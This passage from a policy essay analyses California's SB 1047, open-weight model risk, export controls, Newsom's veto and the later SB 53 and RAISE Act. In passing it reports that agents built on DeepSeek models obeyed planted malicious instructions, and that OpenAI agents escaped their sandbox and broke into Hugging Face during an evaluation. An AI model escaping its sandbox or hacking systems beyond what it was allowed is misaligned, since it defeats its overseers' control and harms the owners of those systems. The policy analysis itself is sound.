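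a16z's other objections to the clause were weaker. It argued that every model would need a kill switch, since a developer could not know before training whether the bill would cover the model. But developers plan and price their training runs in advance, and few would come near $100 million by accident. It also compared kill switches to encryption backdoors that hackers could exploit. That would be a serious problem if the switch had to be inside the files people downloaded, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can already shut it down by turning them off.

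Li published her article four days after a16z's letter, so she was addressing the same version of the bill. Its wording supported her statement that all models over the threshold needed a kill switch as much as it supported a16z's claim. It gave much less support to her prediction that programs people had downloaded "will be deleted", because those programs were derivatives that other people held. The July text did let the attorney general ask a court to order a model's deletion, but an order against the developer would not have erased other people's copies.

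Marcus corrected Li on this point, but Brookings called the accuracy of her claim "more ambiguous". Brookings's assessment is fairer to what she wrote in early August, although the same claim about the final bill would be false.

The final text kept one way to stop an outsider's copy of a model, through the operator of the computing cluster rather than the developer. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to shut off the machines that customer used to train or run models. A startup running an open model on a very large rented cluster could have lost its service this way. The California Legislature also told developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure before carrying it out.

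### Who answers for a modified copy?

The rules on modified copies mattered more to open developers than the shutdown clause, which attracted most of the attention. Li wrote that the bill would hold the original developer liable along with whoever misused the model. NVCA objected that developers would have to vouch for a model "even if someone removes all the protections" they had added.

Wiener promised that open-source developers would not be liable for models that others had substantially fine-tuned, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. His 5 June amendment set the threshold for substantial fine-tuning at 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original model. Two weeks later he changed it to a fixed 3×10^25 FLOP. The two thresholds were almost the same for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, but for one trained with 10^27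 FLOP, the threshold fell from 2.5×10^26 to 3×10^25 FLOP, about an eighth as much. The fixed threshold therefore released the original developers of very large models from liability after less fine-tuning.

Below that line, the original developer remained responsible, but its responsibility was narrower than Li and NVCA suggested. The final text applied the continuing duties, such as cybersecurity and reporting incidents, only to derivatives that the developer controlled. Other duties applied before release and covered derivatives no matter who controlled them. The developer had to test whether altered versions posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, explain how its tests accounted for alterations, and take reasonable care to install safeguards.

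A developer thus had to consider misuse in advance but did not have to control what users did afterwards. This answers much of the worry from Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face that controlling how people use open models would violate users' privacy. It also answers Li's complaint that nobody can predict every use of a model, since the bill covered only catastrophes and required only reasonable care.

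The bill also excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to it. If a criminal added a released model to hacking tools that would have worked as well without it, the model's developer would not have been responsible.

Developers had to take reasonable care that people could trace a model's actions, and those of its derivatives, back to the model. This duty fitted open models badly, because a company that publishes its weights has no records of what happens on other people's machines, while a company that hosts its model can keep them. For open models, the duty would have depended heavily on how the words "to the extent reasonably possible" were interpreted.

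### Can publishing a model be reasonable care?

Outsiders can cheaply remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that nobody can recall the model after that. A careful developer therefore has to judge an open release by what the model can do without its safeguards.

Suppose two companies train equally capable models, and each model would give real help with a biological weapon if it had no safeguards. The first company keeps its weights private, blocks dangerous requests, watches for suspicious customers and closes their accounts. The second publishes its weights with the same refusals built in. The first company might well have taken reasonable care, but the second would struggle to show that it had, because it knew that users could remove the refusals, which were its main protection. SB 1047 would have treated the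 open model more strictly here, although it had no special rule against open models.

Brookings accepted that SB 1047 would make open release harder if a jury thought it careless to publish a dangerous model without restrictions. It added that existing negligence law might already have the same effect. That is plausible for a lawsuit after a disaster, but SB 1047 would also have prohibited the release beforehand if an unreasonable risk remained.

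The final text gave courts four things to consider, none of them decisive:

- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully the developer had followed it;
- how it compared with the protocols of developers with comparably powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

The comparison with other developers could have hurt open release. An open developer's precautions would have looked poor if every rival at the same level kept its weights private and monitored its customers, but normal if several careful companies had already published similar models.

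An openly released model could therefore have met the bill's duties if it was not very dangerous without safeguards, or if it added little to existing dangers. A model that gave criminals a new way to cause mass casualties probably could not have. The bill would not have ended open release in 2024, when no open model reached its computing threshold. But it would have limited how dangerous an open model could be, and if models improved faster than society's defences, that limit would eventually have kept the best ones closed.

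A developer near the limit could, for example, have run a new model on its own servers for six months, watched how people tried to misuse it, and then decided whether to publish the weights. It would have learned from real attacks while it could still respond to them, but researchers would have received any published weights six months later.

### Measuring marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that releasing a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and information. A model that explains how anthrax spreads adds little marginal risk if a library book explains it equally well.

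Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a successful biological attack in a given year is 1 in 10,000 and that a new model would raise it to 1.2 in 10,000. The marginal risk is 0.2 in 10,000, or 1 in 50,000. If the attack would do $1 trillion of damage, the release adds an expected $20 million of harm a year. Someone who looked only at the total risk would blame the model for $120 million. Focusing only on the small increase in probability is also a mistake, because it might lead someone to forget how much damage an attack would do.

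SB 1047 used this idea from the start. The first version counted a harm only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The committee thought this too generous because, for example, the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree could argue that stabbing people with a kitchen knife was just as easy. The amended bill excluded only harm from information that was already publicly accessible.

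The committee also saw a gap in its new wording, since information found online might have come from another advanced AI. Each release therefore changes the baseline for judging the next model. If ten successive models each raised the risk by 5 percent, the total risk would rise by 63 percent, although each developer could truthfully say that its own model had added little.

Wiener's final text partly closed the gap by excluding from the baseline any information that people could get only from other covered models. A developer could not have defended its release by pointing out that a rival's covered model gave the same instructions. But the exclusion did not apply to models below the threshold, so a capable, cheaply trained model would still have changed the baseline. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* also expected judges to ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway,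 which might have made the rival's model relevant again.

### What the evaluations found

In the July 2024 report that Lofgren cited, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration assessed marginal risk, meaning the risk that open-weight models add beyond that of closed models and existing technology. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at the time but did not rule out future ones.

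The most direct way to measure marginal risk is to give the same task to people with and without a model. OpenAI did this in early 2024 with 50 biology experts and 50 students, who answered questions about creating a biological threat. All of them could use the internet, and half the experts and half the students also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with about 25 people in each of the four groups, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. GPT-4 was also a closed model and far weaker than the models of 2026.

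OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it in 2025. The company's researchers tried to make the model as capable as they could in biology and hacking, as a determined attacker might, then compared it with other open models and with o3, one of OpenAI's closed models (Wallace et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Even the altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, which the company had rated below its "high" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open models, it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not advance the frontier much.

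OpenAI was judging its own product and wanted to release it, although outside experts reviewed its methods. The study still shows that an open developer can do the kind of testing SB 1047 called for, including tests of altered copies, and then release the model. The results also depend heavily on the baseline, since the slight increase in biology would have been larger if other developers had not already released capable open models.

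In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's best. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its refusals, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to obey malicious instructions that testers had planted to divert them from their work.

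Those figures describe different dangers. The planted instructions threaten honest businesses that use the model. The 94 percent figure shows that DeepSeek's refusals were weak, but stronger refusals would not have protected the public much once the weights were available. The gap in ability is the important result for criminal misuse. It suggests that DeepSeek's models added less to the risk of cyberattacks than an open release of the best American model would have.

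That gap has been too small to be reassuring. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel estimated that the best open models trailed closed ones by about 15 percent in performance, and thought the gap might keep closing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, estimated the lag at less than a year. If it stays that short, by the summer of 2027 open models will have hacking abilities like those of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. People with copies could then use those abilities without any company monitoring them.

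### Europe's partial exemption

The European Union's AI Act exempts some open models from paperwork but not from safety duties. The developer of a general-purpose model normally has to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. A developer is exempt from this requirement if it publishes the weights, along with information on the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

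The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack, whether or not it publishes the weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was trained with well over 10^25 FLOP.

The licence must also be genuinely open. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or limit the number of users. Meta's Llama licence would probably not qualify, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes responsible for the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Wiener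 tried a similar proportional rule on 5 June 2024 and then abandoned it.

The EU's AI Act exempts small open developers from most of the paperwork and requires the largest ones to test their models. The largest must also reduce systemic risks, but the Act, like SB 1047, does not specify whether safeguards that users can remove are enough. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, which would stop further official downloads but would not retrieve the copies people already have.

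### The same tests for every model

Some writers oppose banning open models but want them to face the same tests as closed ones. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agreed with the companies behind the July 2026 appeals that a ban would be "a terrible idea". But it argued that their campaign had "overshot its mark", because developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, proposes mandatory safety testing for Chinese models as well.

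Treating open and closed models equally is sensible because a model's licence makes no difference to the people harmed. But the requirements for passing the same safety test have to differ, because a closed model can rely on its safeguards while an open model has to be safe enough without them.

Testing requirements also work only on developers over whom a government has authority. In a letter about SB 1047 published by the House Science Committee Democrats, members of Congress wrote that if California restricted a model's release, a developer could publish it in another state and Californians could still download it. This argument was not very persuasive in 2024, when few companies could afford to train a covered model and almost all of them wanted customers in California. It is more persuasive when applied to Chinese companies, which now make the best open-weight models. The US government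 could forbid American cloud companies to offer an untested Chinese model, but people could still download it from a website abroad.

Developers also need to know which tests apply to them. The Trump administration has a framework for reviewing powerful models but had not published it by October 2026. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…*, Conner (2026) wrote that it was unclear which models the framework covered. This uncertainty is worse for open developers than for closed ones, because a company cannot undo an open release if it learns of an objection afterward.

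### Export controls before and after release

Export controls are federal rules on moving goods, technology and information across borders, as Cremean (2026) explains in a law journal article on their use for AI. They can also apply inside the United States when a foreign citizen receives controlled technology.

The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed how powerful export controls are against a closed model. It required a licence before any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, could access Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). The order worked because the company held the only copies. It also raised the legal question of whether using a model counts as exporting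 it when the weights never leave the company's servers.

Once a model's weights are published, no company can shut down the copies other people run. The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 covered the weights of some advanced closed models but excluded any that developers had published. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, noted that this left most open-source AI development outside the controls. A company would have needed a licence to send its unpublished weights to a customer in some countries, but not to publish them worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

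The exclusion was odd but hard to avoid. An article on software export bans in Just Security argued that controls on open models would force developers to check who their users were, "destroying the core of open access", and would do little about misuse inside the United States. Requiring a licence for publication would stop a dangerous American release if officials acted in time, but it would also raise the free-speech problems the government faced when it tried to control encryption.

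Shutting down American open-weight development might also help Chinese developers. Many governments, universities and startups cannot afford to train frontier models and will build on whichever open ones they can get. Another Just Security article warned that a shutdown would push them towards Chinese models. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares China's strategy to Huawei's in telecommunications: give the weights away, then sell related products to customers who have come to depend on the models. A bill that advanced in Congress in September 2026 would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

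Khawam argues that export controls can still work on open-weight models, "but only at the right chokepoints". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for abandoning controls that fail to achieve their aims, and points instead to the companies that provide access to models. Controls on hosting companies are promising because the largest models need expensive hardware. If each parameter takes one byte, a model with a trillion parameters needs a terabyte of memory, or 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most people who want to use such a model will rent the chips, and the company that rents them out can refuse a customer.

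SB 1047's rule for computing clusters relied on the same fact, but it applied only to customers with enough computing power to train a covered model. Running a model takes far less, so a rule for hosts would have to cover much smaller customers to catch a criminal with 13 rented chips. That rule would also require checks on thousands of ordinary businesses. It would still miss small models, because one with 30 billion parameters needs about 30 gigabytes, which fits on a good desktop computer.

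## Should the law regulate AI models or their uses?

Many of the disputes over SB 1047's wording came from a deeper disagreement about responsibility. In *Kill AI Bill* (August 2024), the journalist Casey Newton asked whether people should blame the AI or the person who used it when an AI causes harm. Many opponents wanted the law to regulate uses, so that a bank or a criminal would be responsible for what they did with a model. SB 1047 regulated the models themselves and imposed duties on developers before anyone had used their models.

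### Andrew Ng's electric motor

Andrew Ng argued that legislators should regulate applications, not the underlying technology. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, he defined a technology as a tool that people can apply in many ways, and an application as a specific use of it to meet particular customers' needs. An electric motor is a technology that becomes part of an application when someone puts it in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng wrote in TIME that an AI provider cannot control what people do with its technology or guarantee that nobody will misuse it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted the state's chamber of commerce, which concluded that liability should "rest with the user who intended to do harm".

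The argument for regulating uses works well for many everyday harms. A bank might use one model both to draft letters and to reject mortgage applications. Only the second use calls for strict rules, such as a duty to explain each rejection, and the model's developer may not know about it. Colorado passed a law of this kind in May 2024, covering AI systems that help make decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. Foley & Lardner said it was widely considered the first comprehensive AI legislation in the United States. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Ng also said he would welcome a ban on nonconsensual deepfake pornography.

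The comparison with motors is less convincing for catastrophes. Someone who wants to build a guided bomb still needs explosives, a guidance system and the skill to put them together, so the motor contributes very little. A general-purpose model might supply that skill on request. The line between technology and application is also blurred in practice, because the largest developers sell both. OpenAI, for example, makes ChatGPT, which is an application by Ng's definition, as well as the models behind it.

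### Users who ignore the law

Supporters of duties on developers argue that some users would not be restrained by any rule about use. A bank will stop using a model for mortgages if the law requires it, because it could lose its licence. But someone who plans to poison a city's water has already decided to commit a far worse crime than breaking an AI rule. If a model could help, its developer may be the last party able to prevent the attack, by finding the dangerous ability in tests and blocking it. And when a model does damage without a user directing it to, there may be no user at fault.

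American law already regulates some ordinary products as well as their misuse. Most people who buy cold medicine containing pseudoephedrine have a cold, but a few use it to make methamphetamine. That is a crime, and federal law also tries to prevent it by requiring pharmacies to keep the medicine behind the counter, check each buyer's identity and limit how much they sell to one person.

The developer is sometimes not the last point of prevention. A water utility can change its default passwords, and a company that makes DNA to order can refuse a suspicious customer. But the United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and an attacker can pick the worst defended. A developer can help protect all of them by correcting one model, at least until it publishes the weights.

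Ng's argument is therefore a good one against using a bill like SB 1047 to prevent mortgage discrimination, but a weak one against using it to prevent attacks on water supplies. A state can have laws on both AI models and their uses, since these laws deal with different harms.

### An attack on a water plant

A hypothetical case helps illustrate what SB 1047 would have changed. A company spends $200 million on computing to train a model. Before release, a tester reports that the model can write working attacks on the equipment that controls chemical doses at water plants. The company releases the model without making a $5 million fix. A year later, a criminal uses the model's step-by-step instructions to attack a California water plant, injuring 300 people and causing $600 million in damage.

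Under ordinary tort law, the injured residents and the utility could sue the criminal, who probably has little money or lives abroad. They could also sue the developer for negligence. California's Civil Code imposes a general duty to avoid injuring others through carelessness, according to the California Legislature's 2025 analysis of an AI liability bill. The residents would have to prove that the developer owed them this duty, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that its failure caused their injuries. They might also sue the utility if it had neglected its own security, although public agencies have special protections.

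Carelessness would be the easiest part to prove. A common way to judge reasonable care, which the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, is to compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. If the $5 million fix would have lowered the chance of the attack by one percentage point, it would have prevented an expected loss of $6 million, so the company should have made it. If it would have lowered the chance by only half a point, it would have prevented an expected loss of $3 million, and the company might have been entitled to skip it.

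The developer would have better arguments about duty and causation, including that the criminal caused the injuries. Californian courts often reject this defence when the crime was foreseeable, and the tester's report suggests that it was. But in 2024 nobody could be sure how a court would apply these rules to a general-purpose model. A restaurant that lost only income when it closed for a week without water would probably get nothing. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected similar negligence claims from businesses near a huge gas leak.

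The early bill would have let the state sue before anyone was hurt. Under the 5 June text from the California Legislature, the attorney general could seek a penalty for any violation, such as releasing the model despite an unreasonable risk. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the training compute cost for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one, or $20 million and $60 million in this case. The previous draft had based the percentages on the model's total development cost, excluding labour. After the attack, a court could also have awarded damages to the victims and ordered the company to delete the model. According to Orrick (2024), the bill as of July still let the attorney general ask for a model's deletion "in special cases".

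The final bill kept the percentages but allowed these penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill set no such condition for injunctions, but Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* pointed out that California courts grant them only against acts that threaten irreparable injury. The attorney general would therefore usually have had to wait until harm had occurred or was close. An employee who passed on the tester's report before the release might have given the state enough evidence to go to court.

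| Who could act against the developer | Ordinary tort law | 5 June text | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured residents and the utility | Negligence suit for their losses | The same suit | The same suit |
| Attorney general, before the attack | No negligence claim, because nobody is hurt | Penalty of up to $20 million | Injunction if the release threatens irreparable injury; penalty only if the threat to the public is imminent |
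| Attorney general, after the attack | General laws only, such as public nuisance | Penalty of up to $20 million, damages for victims, deletion of the model | Penalty of up to $20 million, damages, injunction |

The bill allowed penalties for harm short of a catastrophe. If the utility had stopped the attack after $60,000 of damage, the attorney general could still have sought up to $20 million, provided that the company's violation of the bill had caused the damage. Both Wiener, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, and Brookings wrote as if only a catastrophe would count.

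The bill was also narrower than some critics feared. In Dean Ball's example, which Chamber of Progress publicised, a model wrote the phishing email for an attack on a wastewater plant, but the hacker wrote all the malicious code himself. The attack would almost certainly not have counted as a critical harm, because the model neither carried it out nor gave "precise instructions" for it.

### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

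The company in this example would have failed every standard that Wiener tried, but the differences between them would have mattered to a more careful company. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in April 2024 exempted developers from the bill's main duties only if they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. By June the bill required "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks, and in August Wiener changed this to reasonable care.

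Reasonable care depends on what a developer did, while reasonable assurance requires confidence in the result. A developer that ran every test a careful company would run would have taken reasonable care, but if the results were ambiguous, it might be unable to give reasonable assurance that the model was safe.

Opponents often described the earlier standard as stricter than it was. Caltech researchers called the required confidence "virtually impossible", although under the bill assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. Brookings thought the old wording probably did demand more than reasonable care, a standard courts have applied for hundreds of years. It expected the change to reasonable care to make safety work less rigorous and the law more certain.

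The amendment relaxed the bill less than its supporters and critics generally assumed. The California Legislature's final text still banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill listed considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, but did not expressly apply them to this ban. A developer with ambiguous test results could therefore have taken reasonable care and still faced an argument that its release was illegal.

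Ng worried that a developer might release a model with safeguards it sincerely thought reasonable, and that years later, after opinions about AI had changed, an "aggressive prosecutor" might persuade a jury that they were not. Hindsight is a real problem, but it affects every negligence case, including those that victims could already bring. The bill would have added a government plaintiff with a large legal staff. It would also have left the developer with a detailed record, made before the release, of its tests and reasoning, which a careful company could use as evidence.

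Wiener's drafts of SB 1047 gave juries some guidance. The June text required the planned Frontier Model Division to propose model jury instructions covering factors such as how rigorous a company's safety protocol was and whether following it might have prevented the harm. The August amendments put similar considerations in the bill itself. Ball, who opposed the bill, said on a Lawfare podcast after the veto that publishing safety plans was a good idea, partly because it would help clarify the standard of reasonable care.

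### How much of the liability was new?

Opponents warned that SB 1047 would create severe new liability, but Brookings wrote that tort law already required AI developers to take reasonable care. It argued that the bill therefore "largely clarifies" what that meant for frontier models and did not create new, potentially burdensome standards.

The penalties were small compared with the damages that existing law might impose. In the water plant case, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $20 million, a thirtieth of the $600 million in damage. Only the attorney general could have sought those penalties, while any injured person can sue for negligence.

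But Brookings's account leaves out several new obligations in SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to hire an outside auditor, publish a safety plan and report incidents within 72 hours, none of which negligence law requires. It would also have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to its customers, so a large developer could not have required a startup to cover that liability in exchange for access to its model.

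The bill would probably have helped private plaintiffs too, although it gave them no new right to sue. California courts presume that someone who broke a safety law was negligent if the violation caused the kind of injury the law aims to prevent. The residents could have argued that the company was negligent because it violated SB 1047, and the company would then have had to justify its decision.

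The largest uncertainty is whether existing law already required developers to protect strangers from criminals who use their models. No court had settled this, though Wiener and Brookings wrote as if the answer were clear. If developers already had this duty, SB 1047 would mostly have given the state a way to enforce it. Otherwise, the bill would have created a major new liability, because its final text also let the attorney general recover damages, which could have been far larger than the penalty.

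The bill's power to prevent harm depended heavily on when the state could sue. In the hypothetical case, skipping the fix saves the company $5 million but adds $6 million in expected damages if victims always win their suits, or $3 million if they win half. The final bill adds a one percent chance of a $20 million penalty. That is an expected penalty of $200,000, which would hardly change the decision. Under the June text, the company could owe $20 million even if no attack happened. If the state had a one-in-three chance of finding and proving the violation, the expected penalty would be about $6.7 million, more than the cost of the fix.

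Brookings was right that the August change "significantly decreases the protective power" of the bill. But the change also made the state less likely to punish a developer for a harmless release because officials and the developer disagreed about an uncertain risk. Such disagreements would have been common because AI safety tests were still immature in 2024.

In 2025 California strengthened ordinary liability instead. Assembly Bill 316 prevents people who developed, modified or used an AI from claiming in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. The Assembly passed it by 70 votes to 1, according to the California Legislature (2025), and Newsom signed it that October. Another analysis by the California Legislature argued that the threat of negligence suits encourages companies to invest in testing and monitoring. If an AI agent attacked a water plant without instructions, its developer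 could still deny having been careless but could not blame the agent. Because the law applies to both developers and users, a court can divide responsibility according to what each did.

### Newsom's veto message

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the key question was whether regulation should depend on the cost and computing power needed to develop a model or on the system's actual risks. He faulted the bill for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of large systems, without considering whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

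His second objection was that the bill did not cover smaller models. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous," he wrote, and he argued that a law covering only the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, and mentioned guidance that the federal US AI Safety Institute was preparing. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider that institute's guidance.

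The message supports Ng's position more than any other critic's. In a statement to the US Senate, Ng had said that a model's size is a poor measure of risk, just as a motor's horsepower is, because both weak and powerful motors can be used in dangerous medical devices. Y Combinator had expressed similar doubts about using computing power as a measure. But Ng concluded that the law should not regulate models of any size, whereas Newsom's worry about small models could justify regulating more models.

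Newsom gave much less support to the investors' other arguments. He mentioned innovation and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he did not mention startups, open-weight models, lawsuits or prison. He disagreed with people who said there was no problem to solve, or that California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

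His objection about deployment fits discrimination and privacy better than the harms in SB 1047. In the water plant case, the utility never deployed the model. The criminal used it on an ordinary computer, which no regulator would have classed as a high-risk environment. The complaint about basic functions has a similar weakness, because the same model may be able to summarise an email and plan an attack. The bill required tests of the model and did not add separate duties for each simple task.

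Later evidence gave more support to the point about smaller models. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of its models from that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less computing power than SB 1047's threshold. The bill would therefore not have covered them, though they were general-purpose models rather than the specialised ones Newsom had in mind. This was a good reason to change the threshold but a weaker reason to have no law, since a rule that covers only some dangerous models can still prevent harm.

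In a reply his office published the same day, Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom had said the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far", and that the governor's office had not offered this advice while there was still time to amend it. The two criticisms are compatible in principle, because a law based on actual risk could cover a small model that designs pathogens and exempt a huge one that only translates novels. But someone would have to test both models to find out which was dangerous, and Newsom did not say who should test them or when.

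Readers disagreed about whether Newsom's veto message gave his real reasons. *AI bill vetoed, what's next* took it largely at face value, as an objection to regulating general capabilities instead of uses. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that he did "not buy for a second" that Newsom thought the bill was not comprehensive enough. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, gives some support to this doubt because it also selects models by computing power, regardless of where people deploy them. It requires much less of developers than SB 1047 did, so the burden on developers probably mattered more to Newsom than his message suggested.

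## Have safety laws slowed AI development?

Opponents of SB 1047 predicted that it would stifle innovation. Nobody can check that directly because the bill never took effect, but California and New York have since enacted narrower safety laws. If those laws slowed AI development, at least one of these things should have happened: developers released models later or withheld them, investors put less money into Californian AI companies, founders started fewer of them, or developers moved substantial money and staff from research to compliance. Even if the newer laws did no harm, SB 1047 might have, because it required much more.

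### What California and New York enacted

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of academics would help California work out rules for frontier AI. Fei-Fei Li, one of SB 1047's best-known critics, led the group with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Developers would decide how to manage risks and disclose what they did, and outsiders would have ways to check. The group did not argue for any particular bill.

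Wiener already had a small bill before the legislature, SB 53, on whistleblowers and public computing. In July 2025 he expanded it to cover safety disclosures, and in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* he credited the group's recommendations for the new provisions. Li thus helped write the principles behind SB 1047's successor, though she did not necessarily endorse the text.

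Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large frontier developer must:

- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days;
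- publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, or before;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Frontier developers with less revenue have lighter duties. They must also report incidents, but their statement about a new model needs only basic facts such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. a16z later proposed federal disclosure rules that include several of the same facts.

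New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. When Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on amendments with the legislature, which she signed on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explained that the amended act closely follows California's law but differs on incidents, penalties and oversight. Large developers must also file a statement with the state every two years and pay for the office that supervises them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. That office can add reporting requirements, so nobody yet knows the full cost.

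| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Means of full shutdown | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours |
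| Maximum penalty | 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The RAISE Act is not yet in force, so it can have affected AI development only through preparation for it or expectations about it. Almost all the evidence so far concerns SB 53.

### Which objections survived

SB 53 left out the provisions that had caused the most alarm. It has no shutdown requirement, no sworn filings, no customer checks for computing clusters and no duty to prevent misuse of copies that other people have altered. An open-weight developer can publish any model as long as it makes the required disclosures and follows its own plan. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) listed the ban on risky releases, the audits and the regulatory board among the provisions that California had rejected.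 In mid-2025 SB 53 still included an audit duty starting in 2030, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had delayed so that an auditing industry could develop, but Wiener later dropped it.

Some of the same groups objected anyway. The committee's September 2025 analysis listed Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opposed. The state's chamber of commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes. OpenAI also lobbied against the bill. Collin McCune of a16z said the bill had some thoughtful provisions for startups, but complained that it still regulated how developers build models and that other states would follow with their own rules.

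That is a much smaller complaint than the one in a16z's 14-page letter from 2024. Some free-market groups even approved of the law's approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) called mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes so quickly. Critics on the other side thought Wiener had given up too much. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying had weakened the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quoted Newsom's verdict that it "does a little, not enough".

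### How much has the law been used?

An unenforced law can hardly slow companies down unless they fear future enforcement. The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when a watchdog group said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety plan required. OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". The two sides disagreed about what the plan meant, which points to a weakness in the law, since a developer that can be fined for breaking its own plan has a reason to write a vaguer one. Several companies did weaken their safety pledges around this time, but companies had begun doing so before the law, and Anthropic gave other reasons for weakening its pledge.

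The larger test came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. State officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho. Most kinds of incident meet it only if they cause death, injury or catastrophic damage. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* added that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

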